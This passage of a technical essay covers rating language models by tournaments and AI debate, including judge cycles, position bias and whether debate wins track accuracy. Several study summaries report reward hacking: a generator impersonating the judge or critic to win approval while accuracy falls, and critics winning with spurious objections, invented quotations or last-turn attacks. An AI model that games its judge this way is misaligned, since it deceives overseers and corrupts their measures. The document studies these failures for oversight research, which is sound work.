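Marris and colleagues treated language-model evaluation as a three-player game, using August 2024 results from LiveBench, an 18-task benchmark. Two players each choose a model, and the third chooses a task. Each model player gets its model's score minus the other's. The task player gets the size of that difference, which rewards it for choosing tasks that separate the two models. Nash averaging, by contrast, picks the tasks that are hardest for the agents, a problem this design is meant to avoid.

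Elo and plain averages gave almost identical rankings. The deviation ratings tied Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o for first. Claude was strong at writing code, for example, and Gemini at summarising. The models had a clear order by score on each task, so the tie came from their different strengths across tasks. A tie for first under such a method therefore doesn't show that the models beat each other in a circle.

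The rating also can't distinguish a safe player from an exploitable one if both do equally well at equilibrium. Suppose a developer added a fifth competitor to the four checkpoints, a mixture that played B, C or D at random with the equilibrium probabilities. The mixture would break even against each of the three, while B, C and D each lose to one of the others. But the mixture, B, C and D would all have a rating of 0. Marris and colleagues prove that any such mixture gets the average rating of its parts. They see this as an advantage, because adding mixtures to a pool can't distort the ratings, but it hides a difference in exploitability that many developers would care about.

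Marris and colleagues also tested whether the ratings help to select better strategies. Starting with eight random strategies per player, they repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones and measured how far the surviving group was from an equilibrium of the full game. Both deviation ratings and plain averages brought the group closer in a game where the players' interests were strictly opposed, but only deviation ratings did so in a game where they were not. They cite *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that developers get more well-rounded models by improving them against equilibrium-based ratings.

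### A different mixture for each question

A cycle in the overall results can come from adding together questions that each have a clear order. The results among B, C and D would look exactly as they do if there were four kinds of question, and the same checkpoint always won on a given kind:

| Share of questions | Order of the checkpoints |
|---|---|
| 30% | B, D, C |
| 30% | D, C, B |
| 30% | C, B, D |
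| 10% | B, C, D |

B beats D on 70% of these questions, D beats C on 60%, and C beats B on 60%. Each kind of question has its own Condorcet winner, but an overall mixture of 25% B, 50% C and 25% D would choose among the three in the same proportions whatever the question.

Ma and colleagues, in a September 2026 preprint, compute a separate equilibrium mixture for each *context*, which can be a prompt, a task or a group of users. The checkpoints with positive weight are the winners for that context. If the method could distinguish the four kinds of question above, it would return B for the first and fourth, D for the second and C for the third. If people disagree about the answers to a single question, there may still be a cycle within that question, in which case the method returns several winners.

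Nobody compares every pair of models on every prompt, and a log of user votes might contain only one comparison per prompt. Ma and colleagues' system, *NashEval*, first trains a model to predict how each comparison would have come out. It then corrects the predictions using the available votes, giving more weight to comparisons that are rare in the log. In the second stage, it learns to go directly from a context to a mixture, so it doesn't have to solve a new game for every prompt. The researchers prove that small errors in the first stage have a much smaller effect on the mixture. Their result requires every relevant comparison to have some chance of appearing in each context. If users never compared B and D on history questions, you can't tell from the log which is better at history.

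NashEval also adds a penalty to the game, which gives it a single equilibrium that changes gradually with the data, without the sudden jumps of Nash averaging. The penalty can include the cost of running each model, so a more expensive model has to perform better to get the same weight.

A common penalty, based on the squares of the weights, makes the mixture change gradually but loses clone invariance, because it favours spreading weight over more competitors. With a modest penalty of this kind (a coefficient of 0.1, and payoffs equal to the win rate minus the loss rate), the mixture for the four checkpoints is about 28% B, 49% C and 22% D. If we add a copy of C, B's share falls to 25%. Balduzzi and colleagues describe the same trade-off in an older way of smoothing the equilibrium, which is more stable but lets copies affect the result.

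### The methods side by side

| Method | Result for A, B, C and D | Clone invariant? | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | B, C and D tie | No | Who wins each pairing | A copy of one checkpoint can decide the winner |
| Top cycle | B, C and D | Yes | Who wins each pairing | One upset can add a weak checkpoint |
| Ranked pairs | B or C, depending on a tie-break | Yes | Who wins each pairing, and the order of the margins | Overrules a result that may be real |
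| Maximal lottery with margins | 25% B, 50% C, 25% D | Yes | The margin for every pair | A checkpoint's share can fall when it improves |
| Maximal lottery with majorities only | One third each for B, C and D | Yes | Who wins each pairing | B beats the mixture on average |
| Nash averaging | B, C and D tie | Yes | The win rate for every pair | Scores can jump after a tiny change |
| α-Rank with a high α | One third each for B, C and D | No | Who wins each pairing | Treats a 51% win like a 95% win |
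| Deviation ratings | B, C and D tie | Yes | Payoffs for every combination of choices | Can't tell a safe mixture from an exploitable checkpoint |
| NashEval | A mixture for each context | Not with a squared penalty | Logged comparisons with their contexts | Needs some comparisons of every relevant kind in each context |

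## Can the judge create a cycle?

A debate judge's verdicts can form a cycle in two ways. The judge may rank the debaters consistently on every question, but the totals across questions still form a cycle. Or the judge may be inconsistent on a single question, preferring X's answer to Y's, Y's to Z's, and Z's to X's.

### Consistent verdicts that add up to a cycle

Consistent verdicts can produce a cycle, as in the earlier example with four kinds of question. The simplest case has three debaters, X, Y and Z, and three equally common kinds of question. Within each kind, the judge always ranks the debaters in the same order.

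| Kind of question | Judge's order |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | X, Y, Z |
| History | Y, Z, X |
| Law | Z, X, Y |

X beats Y on mathematics and law, Y beats Z on mathematics and history, and Z beats X on history and law. Each wins two-thirds of its debates against the next, which creates a cycle known as the *Condorcet paradox*.

The cycle exists only while each kind of question makes up less than half of the total. If mathematics rose to 60%, X would beat both others and become the Condorcet winner, even if the debaters and the judge stayed the same.

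The paradox becomes more likely as the pool grows. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under its assumption about how preferences vary, any three answers have a fixed minimum chance of forming a cycle, so a large enough set will almost certainly contain one.

Cycles of this kind are easy to find in benchmark data. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) examines results from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, treating measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length as voters. It finds a cycle among three models in 51 of the subjects. But the search covered every set of three measures out of six and many sets of three models. Three voters who rank three models at random produce a cycle one time in 18, so a search this wide should often find one by chance.

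Human votes provide weaker evidence. Lanctot and colleagues found a cycle among three low-ranked models in 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena. The 20 models averaged only about 170 votes per pair, too few to confirm a cycle with narrow margins. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) uses votes from the same site and finds that GPT-4 beat every other model in its selection, so there was still a clear best model.

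### How one judge can go in a circle

A single judge can run into the Condorcet paradox by weighing several criteria. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, give an example with three answers to the same question:

- X is the most rigorous, the second most vivid and the least rich in detail.
- Y is the richest, the second most rigorous and the least vivid.
- Z is the most vivid, the second richest and the least rigorous.

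A judge who prefers whichever answer is better on two of the three criteria will prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. This judge applies the same rule every time, so judging more carefully wouldn't remove the cycle.

A judge could also change criteria from one comparison to the next. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds cycles this way from a public set of rated answers, comparing one pair on honesty and another on helpfulness. This shows how easily ordinary answers can form a cycle, but not how often judges switch criteria.

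*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that something similar happens inside language models. It finds that gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, makes choices in moral dilemmas that are more inconsistent than random error around a single ranking would explain. It proposes that the choices come from a mixture of several rankings, each consistent on its own. A judge that picked one of the three orders in the table above at random for each verdict would prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each two-thirds of the time, even if every verdict were on the same question.

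### The order of the answers

*Position bias* is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most of the model judges it tested favoured the first answer.

Suppose three answers, X, Y and Z, are equally good, and the judge always picks the one shown first in each pair. The verdicts then depend only on the order in which the developer shows the answers. If the developer shows X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X, the verdicts form a cycle. If the developer shows X before both of the others and Y before Z, the verdicts rank X first, Y second and Z third.

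In debates, the order of speaking can have the same effect. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that human judges picked the correct side in 63% of debates when that side spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. Since the experiment balanced the order, the first speaker must have won about 61% of the time. If a developer always let the newer checkpoint speak first, every new checkpoint could pass a 55% promotion gate without any improvement.

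The bias can also favor later speakers. In *Debatrix* (2024), GPT-4 judged debates between four teams. It always chose one of the two teams that spoke in the second half, usually the last team. One possible reason is that the last speaker can rebut the others without facing a rebuttal.

### How often model judges are inconsistent

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured inconsistency on single questions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 questions and instructions on which a judge compares two models' answers. A model's answer to a question is the same whichever opponent it faces, so any cycle on one question must come from the judge.

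The judges were GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The researchers recorded how likely the judge thought each answer was to be the better one, and averaged this probability over both orders of the answers, with two calls per order. They counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

They chose four groups of three models from a pool of 20 and counted the questions on which a group's three pairwise results were non-transitive. This includes cases where X beats Y and Y beats Z, but X ties Z. They repeated the count without the tie range, so that almost all the remaining cases were full cycles.

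| The three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| One well ahead of two close ones | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Two close ones well ahead of the third | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All close | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

Even when GPT-4-Turbo judged three closely matched models, its verdicts formed a full cycle on only 23 of 805 questions (about 3%). Random verdicts would form one on 25% of questions.

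GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts depended so heavily on the order of the answers that its average preference across both orders was often near 50%, which counts as a tie. Without a tie range around 50%, it produced few cycles, perhaps because other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, decided the result. A judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle, so transitive verdicts can still be bad.

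Position bias accounts for much of GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistency. With the three closely matched models, swapping the order of the answers did not change any of its three preferences on 217 questions. Only one of those questions was non-transitive, compared with 67 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause, since some non-transitive cases remain when the order makes no difference, but for these three models there is only one such case. However, the order probably matters most when two answers are nearly equal, and such answers could also produce inconsistent verdicts for other reasons.

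Asking GPT-4-Turbo to explain its reasoning before deciding made it less sensitive to the order but raised the number of non-transitive questions from 68 to 153. Giving it a checklist of criteria instead lowered the number from 68 to 64.

Later models also produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tests judges on long answers to questions, reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

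### Rankings against a fixed baseline

Xu and colleagues then added up the verdicts over all the questions and compared every pair of the 20 models. The totals contained no cycles, but one appeared when they replaced each four-call average with a single call chosen at random: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Choosing one of the four calls at random doesn't change the expected win rates, so this cycle was due to luck.

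Changing the baseline could still change the ranking without a cycle. AlpacaEval normally ranks models by their win rate against one fixed baseline, GPT-4-Turbo. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings, and two rankings agreed on 61% of the places on average.

For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won 50% against the other, but GPT-4-Turbo ranks higher when Claude 3 Opus is the baseline, because it won 72% against Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o won 68%. Over 805 questions, that four-point difference could be partly luck. Counting changes in rank also exaggerates small differences, because when two nearly equal models swap places, both count as having moved.

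### Both orders, more opponents

The simplest remedy is to judge every pair in both orders. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, this reduced non-transitive cases by 17% to 44% compared with choosing one order at random, with the smallest reduction for the closely matched models. It slightly increased the number for GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose contradictory verdicts turned into ties.

How the developer combines the two verdicts also matters. A common rule is to call the result a tie if they disagree. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead adds up the judge's probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss across both orders, and picks the outcome with the highest total. With GPT-4o as the judge, the share of four-answer groups with a non-transitive result fell from 11.7% to 2.8%, and agreement with human-checked labels rose from 78.7% to 81.5%.

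Wang and colleagues found that most of the original violations came from ties. Such violations can be harmless, because a judge may miss the small differences between X and Y and between Y and Z but still detect the larger difference between X and Z.

For the baseline problem, Xu and colleagues recommend a round robin followed by a Bradley-Terry fit. They compared the resulting ranking with one based on human votes in Chatbot Arena. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 86.3%, with 13 of the 190 pairs in the opposite order. AlpacaEval's usual ranking had a correlation of 82.1% with the human ranking, with 17 pairs in the opposite order.

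Both figures include a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. Without it, the numbers of reversed pairs were 35 and 30, so correcting for length helped much more than changing the tournament. (The human ranking had also been adjusted for style, which may have favoured this correction.)

The Bradley-Terry fit still gives each model only one number, so it averages over a cycle, as it did with B, C and D. It would rate X, Y and Z equally and predict a 50% win rate in every pairing, although one side in each pairing wins 67% of the time.

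A round robin also requires many judgments, since the judge has to compare all 190 pairs of models on all 805 questions. Xu and colleagues propose an alternative that needs fewer comparisons, *Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking* (SWIM), which adds models one at a time. Each new model plays a random opponent, and SWIM gives it a provisional rating. SWIM then matches it with the model closest in rating that it hasn't played, updates the new model's rating, and repeats. The number of opponents for each new model grows with the logarithm of the pool size, so ranking 20 models takes 65 pairings. SWIM agreed with the human ranking almost as well as the full round robin did.

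SWIM can miss part of a cycle, though. Suppose A, B and C have joined the pool in that order, and D joins next and plays two of them. If D's first opponent is A, it wins 95% of the time and its provisional rating is closest to C's. It then beats C and ranks first without playing B. If D's first opponent is B, it loses and its rating falls to A's level, so it plays A next and never plays C. D then ranks below B.

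### Removing cycles from a judge's training data

Developers often train a small judge on a larger judge's verdicts, and the small judge can learn the larger one's inconsistencies. Yu and colleagues designed ELSPR to remove contradictory verdicts before training.

ELSPR used Qwen2.5-Max, a large model from Alibaba, to compare 14 models' answers to AlpacaEval questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. For each question, it drew a graph with an arrow from the losing answer to the winning one, or arrows both ways for a tie if the verdict changed with the order. It then identified groups in which a path of arrows leads from every answer to every other. A group of three or more contains non-transitive verdicts unless all of its members tie. Within each group, ELSPR ranked the answers by number of wins and deleted the verdicts that contradicted this ranking, which left about 80%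 of the data.

The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the data and tested it on answers from seven other models. Training on all the data left 64.3% of answers in non-transitive groups, and training on the filtered data lowered this to 50.5%. Deleting a random 20% of the data made little difference.

These percentages are much higher than those of Xu and colleagues because they are shares of individual answers rather than of groups of three. For example, if seven answers are in perfect order except that the last beats the first, all seven belong to one non-transitive group.

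Agreement with human judgements rose only from 66.5% to 67.1% on about 650 questions, so there is little evidence that the filter made the judge more accurate. ELSPR also deletes many verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing cycles rather than reducing position bias.

The filter can't distinguish a mistake from a real conflict between criteria. In the example of the rigorous, rich and vivid answers, each answer has one win, so ELSPR treats all three as tied and deletes every verdict between them. A judge trained on the remaining data has fewer examples of conflicting criteria, and could become more consistent by learning to favour one criterion. People often disagree about such cases too. Yu and colleagues cite an agreement rate of only 65.7% between human annotators.

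### Reporting a debate ranking

In a debate, unlike in AlpacaEval, a cycle on one question could also come from the debaters, because each one's arguments depend on what its opponent argues. A developer can check by having a different judge evaluate the same transcripts. If the cycle disappears, the first judge was probably at least part of the cause. If it remains, it may come from the debates, the mix of questions, or a bias that both judges share.

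Testing for the effect of speaking order requires a new debate with the order reversed, because the second speaker has already seen the first speaker's argument. This takes more work than swapping two written answers.

A ranking of debaters should therefore specify the judge, its instructions and how the developer combined repeated verdicts. It should also give the results for each speaking order. C's 60% against B could be the average of 71% when C speaks first and 49% when it speaks second. Someone who saw only the first figure would think C was much stronger than B, and someone who saw only the second would think they were about equal.

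The developer should also report the share of each kind of question and the results within each kind, so that anyone who expects a different mix can recalculate the win rates.

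## Does winning more debates mark the better checkpoint?

A checkpoint can win more debates because its answers have improved, because its opponent has become weaker, or because it has learned to fool the judge. A developer who looks only at its win record can't tell which of these happened.

### Why self-play win rates can stay flat

The easiest number to record during self-play is how often the model beats a copy of its current self. If both sides have the same job, this number is always about 50%, because the two copies are equally good. Checkpoints A, B, C and D would all score about 50%, even though D beats A 95% of the time.

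When a generator debates a critic, the win rate can take any value, but both sides change with every update. The table shows the share of debates the generator wins in three imaginary training runs.

| | Early generator, early critic | Late generator, early critic | Early generator, late critic | Late generator, late critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both roles improve | 40% | 55% | 25% | 40% |
| Both roles get worse | 40% | 25% | 55% | 40% |
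| The roles go in a circle | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

The first and last columns are the self-play results, and they are 40% in every run. Only the matches between early and late checkpoints distinguish the runs. (The third run has the same numbers as the earlier example with two generators and two critics.)

Kenton and colleagues saw this problem in their own training, where a steady win rate could have meant that both players had stopped learning or that both were still changing. To find out which, they used cross-play, holding one role fixed while varying the other. Cross-play would give a clear answer in the first two runs, but in the third the answer would depend on which critic the developer used.

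### Wins and correct answers

Even against a fixed critic, a higher win rate doesn't have to mean more correct answers. The generator wins when the judge accepts its answer. Suppose that a share q of its answers are correct, and that the judge accepts a share a of the correct answers and a share b of the wrong ones. The generator's win rate is then

w = qa + (1 − q)b.

Training can change all three quantities on the right. The numbers in this table are invented.

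| Checkpoint | Correct answers (q) | Correct answers accepted (a) | Wrong answers accepted (b) | Win rate (w) | Judge's correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 90% | 30% | 72% | 0.61 |
| More accurate | 75% | 90% | 30% | 75% | 0.60 |
| Less accurate but more convincing | 65% | 90% | 50% | 76% | 0.45 |
| More accurate, facing a critic that fools the judge | 75% | 60% | 10% | 47.5% | 0.43 |

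The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which Kenton and colleagues use to measure how well the judge performs. It is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the symbols above, it equals (a − b)√(q(1 − q)/(w(1 − w))).

A developer without an answer key sees only the win rate, and would pick the third checkpoint, which has the fewest correct answers. Win rates rank checkpoints correctly if the judge accepts correct answers at a higher rate (a) than wrong ones (b), and both rates stay the same across checkpoints. But training to win rewards the model for raising b and its critic for lowering a.

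### DeepMind's debate training

Kenton and colleagues tracked both wins and correct answers throughout their training runs. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The same model played generator and critic, with different prompts, and a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was the judge. Working alone, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was the weaker model for most of the run.

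Both players could reason privately before writing, and the judge saw only what they wrote after that. The judge voted eight times on whether the generator's final answer was correct. The generator's reward was the fraction of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest, so a six-to-two vote for the generator gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and lost reward in proportion to any excess.

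The researchers compared debate with a baseline that had the same judge but no critic, and with a run that used the answer key for its rewards.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after a debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key. This estimate comes from only four debate runs, three baseline runs and one run with the answer key. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

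The bigger difference came after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, accuracy then fell while the judge's approval kept rising, as with the third checkpoint in the invented table. The generator had learned to write passages pretending to be the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such passages by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, accuracy stayed close to its peak, and the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer.

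Testing the win rate on fresh questions would not have exposed the baseline's problem. The judge's approval rose on both training and held-out problems, with a much smaller gap between them than in the run with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools the judge may work on almost any question, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem.

They also tried showing the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarding the one it preferred, which is how many contests between checkpoints work. In a preliminary experiment, the generator learned to exploit the judge faster this way than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness.

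Other results suggest that winning and being right usually went together, at least early in training. In one experiment, researchers prompted the generator to give a wrong final answer. Training to win overrode this instruction, and accuracy recovered to roughly the same peak as in the ordinary runs. Their explanation is that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

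A critic's wins are harder to interpret. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and another told it to make the strongest case against every solution, but training erased the difference. Critics often conceded at first but rarely did later, and they learned to object to ambiguous wording as well as real gaps. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues froze the generator and trained the critic with the answer key. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well but was slow to learn how to persuade the judge of the right verdict, so a critic can lose a debate even when it correctly identifies a solution as wrong.

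In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues explain that they keep only the generator's first answer at deployment. The best checkpoint for their purposes is therefore the one with the most accurate first answers. The critic's win rate matters only through its effect on those answers.

### Stopping without an answer key

The researchers used the answer key to find the checkpoints with the peak accuracies in the table. A developer without an answer key would have to guess when to stop training, and Kenton and colleagues warn that training past the peak can greatly reduce accuracy. Their solution is to make the choice of checkpoint matter less. If accuracy levels off near its peak, as it did with debate, a developer can keep a late checkpoint and lose little accuracy.

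But the researchers needed the answer key to establish that accuracy had levelled off. They say the most important open question is whether debate's benefits carry over to tasks where nobody can check the answers. In such tasks, a judge may find it much harder than in mathematics to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

The result also depended on the word limit. In preliminary runs without it, the critic ended up fooling the judge and accuracy collapsed. A developer could have noticed the problem without an answer key, because the critic was winning on almost all prompts. An extreme self-play win rate is therefore a useful warning, but a steady one isn't evidence that nothing is wrong.

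A critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. With a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, though the generator's accuracy remained stable.

### A generator that loses more and answers better

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a concurrent project that trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, in a similar game. Its generator also became more accurate, but its critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In a four-turn version, the critic learned to call the solution correct at first and attack it only in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply. The generator resembles the fourth checkpoint in the invented table, which has high accuracy and a low win rate.

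Accuracy can rise even when the generator loses most of its debates, because the training method compares several attempts at the same question. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Correct attempts still receive more reward on average, so training makes them more common. Accuracy can improve as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones, even if both acceptance rates are falling.

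The two projects differed in too many ways for us to say which difference made the critic's tricks so much more successful. The smaller model could already solve most of its problems at the start, and Kenton and colleagues believe this is why the project limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. They used harder problems and more capable models.

### Selecting for wins without training

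Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested the link between wins and accuracy without training a model. It used *best-of-N* selection, which draws N answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Like training, this makes high-scoring answers more common, and it lets researchers optimize the generator and the critic separately.

The researchers used 28 questions from three sources: programming problems from LiveCodeBench, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, which had to answer yes or no immediately. They used the probability it gave to "yes" as the generator's chance of winning.

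With no critic, selecting harder for wins raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems, where the win rate also rose. A developer who saw only the win rates would have thought that the model had improved on both tasks.

Adding a critic reversed the decline on the programming problems. With the critic, the generator won less often but its selected solutions were more often correct, so win rates from different debate formats are not comparable.

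One of the programming problems shows how much a verdict can depend on the opponent. The program had to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point on a star-shaped network. Its formula gave the right answer for the sample case but is wrong in general. The program had a 59% chance of winning against a critique that failed to find a case where the formula breaks down, and a 0% chance against another critique that used a network with two arms of one point each. The second critic said that the formula gives 6 for this network and that the correct answer is 4. The correct answer is actually 5, so the critic was right that the formula fails but won with faulty arithmetic.

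Selecting better critiques, as opposed to just adding a critic, made no measurable difference to overall accuracy. It appeared to help on five of the ten programming problems, because stronger critiques were more likely to contain a working counterexample. It hurt on another problem, where not even the strongest critiques contained one. The researchers consider the overall result inconclusive.

Part of the difficulty is statistical. If we draw n times with replacement from a pool of N and keep the best, the chance of keeping the item ranked r, counting up from the worst, is

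(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

In a pool of 50 critiques, the single best one has an 18% chance of being chosen with ten draws and a 33% chance with 20. As the number of draws increases, the result depends more on a few critiques that happened to be in the pool, so small effects are hard to detect.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that the critic has to train alongside the generator, because debate with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline in their preliminary runs. Both findings could be right, since best-of-N can only choose among answers the model already gives, while training can teach the generator new tricks that a frozen critic has never encountered. Arcadia Alignment's researchers also suggest that a stronger critic might help once the generator has learned to beat the ordinary one.

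### When a critic makes the judge more reliable

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined when a critic helps. They tested five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge on programming problems and visual puzzles, again without training. The critic could agree or disagree with the solution. In the comparison condition, the generator argued for its own solution and no critic responded.

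In three pairings, adding the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. The share of correct solutions that the judge rejected hardly changed. In the formula, b fell and a stayed about the same, as a developer would want. In the other two pairings, the critic had no measurable effect on how well the judge did.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both conditions before relying on a debate. With only five pairings, though, it is still a hypothesis that these conditions make debate succeed. The successful pairings also had the most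 capable models, so general ability might explain the difference.

The effect of a rebuttal also varies between studies. Elasky and colleagues found that removing rebuttals made no measurable difference. Arcadia Alignment found that a rebuttal improved accuracy on programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on Lean proofs. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, a rebuttal did not help with the standard judge, but it helped when they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often invented quotations from the solution, and a rebuttal let the generator answer them. With a rebuttal, accuracy under the weakened judge nearly matched accuracy under the standard judge without one.

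Someone comparing checkpoints should therefore use the same format and judge for all of them. Even then, a checkpoint could be better at exploiting that format without being more accurate.

### Do higher-rated debaters lead judges to the truth?

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) rated debaters from tournament results and then checked whether the highest-rated ones helped the judge reach the right answer. The questions were about short stories. Two debaters who could read the story argued for different answers, one correct and one wrong. The judge couldn't read the story but could see which of the debaters' quotations from it were genuine.

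The researchers made 20 debaters from four language models by varying how each selected or revised its arguments. They ran a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Every debater argued both sides, so none benefited from getting the easier answer. Each received an overall Elo rating and separate ratings for arguing the correct and incorrect answers.

Rating a debater separately for arguing the correct answer and the incorrect one connects persuasiveness to truth. When a debater argues against a copy of itself, one copy has the correct answer, and the judge is right whenever that copy wins. If the debater's rating is 100 points higher when it argues for the correct answer, the Elo formula predicts that the judge will be right 64% of the time. Self-play can be informative here because the researchers can check which side has the correct answer.

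Khan and colleagues found that debaters with higher overall ratings had a larger advantage when arguing for the correct answer. Judges were also more accurate when those debaters debated copies of themselves on questions the tournament hadn't used. So in this setting, the debaters that won more often helped the judge find the truth.

The opposite happened with a single *consultant*, a model that argues for one answer with no opponent. As consultants became more persuasive, the judge became less accurate, because the improvement helped them more when they defended wrong answers. With GPT-4-Turbo in both roles and the best of 16 arguments selected each time, the judge was right 76% of the time after a debate and 54% after a consultation.

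The debaters' ratings also changed when the researchers repeated the matches with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. Stronger judges were more accurate and produced wider gaps between the debaters' ratings.

This is better evidence about different models than about checkpoints of one model. The language model a debater used was the strongest predictor of its rating, and a more capable model may be better at both winning and finding the truth. Successive checkpoints differ less in general ability, so a new trick could account for more of the difference in their win rates.

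*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) is more relevant to the question about checkpoints because its debaters were trained to win. It was the first study to find that such training made the judge more accurate, after earlier attempts had found no significant gain. Kenton and colleagues note that it used a two-answer version of the same reading test and assigned each debater the wrong answer half of the time. Since the debaters didn't choose their answers, the result concerns the judge's accuracy and doesn't show that a checkpoint that wins more debates would give more correct answers by itself.

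### A clear ranking with no truth to check

Some questions have no correct answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model debated every other, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

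When both sides argued at the same time, o3 had an Elo rating of 111 and Claude Sonnet 4 had 13, while the other two models were below zero. The judge largely followed its own opinions, choosing the same side of a given question in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever models were debating. This didn't favour any model, since each argued both sides, but it left relatively few verdicts that depended on which model argued better.

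Different measures of quality also gave conflicting results. Carro and colleagues first asked each model for its own view on every question. Models won more debates when they argued for that view, but when GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it rated the ones against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. A developer who chooses debaters by wins could therefore prefer a different checkpoint from one who chooses them by the quality of their arguments.

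### Have these studies looked for cycles?

A tournament can produce ratings without showing whether the debaters have a consistent order. Carro and colleagues tested whether their ratings fitted the results better than coin-flipping, and found overwhelming evidence that they did. This result shows that some debaters are more persuasive than others, but the test doesn't check for cycles.

With enough debates, B, C and D would pass the same test even though they form a cycle. B wins slightly more often than D overall, so at the win rates in the matrix, about 225 debates per pair would be enough to reject coin-flipping. If each had instead beaten the next 60% of the time, their fitted ratings would be equal, and the test would detect no difference between them however many debates they held.

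In Carro and colleagues' debates where the sides took turns, o3 had a clear advantage over each of the other three models, so it is the Condorcet winner in that format. A cycle could exist only among the other three and would not affect which model is best.

Khan and colleagues' tournament would have missed most cycles, because each debater played only four matches. At most 40 of the 1,140 groups of three debaters could have all played one another.

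Kenton and colleagues looked for cycling between checkpoints in the run with a 100-word limit. Their heatmap has generator checkpoints as columns and critic checkpoints as rows, with colour showing how often the generator won. They saw no clear cycling, but no two opponents were more than 5% of the training run apart.

The heatmap therefore covers only a narrow band along the diagonal. If a run saved both roles every 5%, including the starting model, it would have 21 generators and 21 critics, or 441 possible pairings. The band would contain 61 of them.

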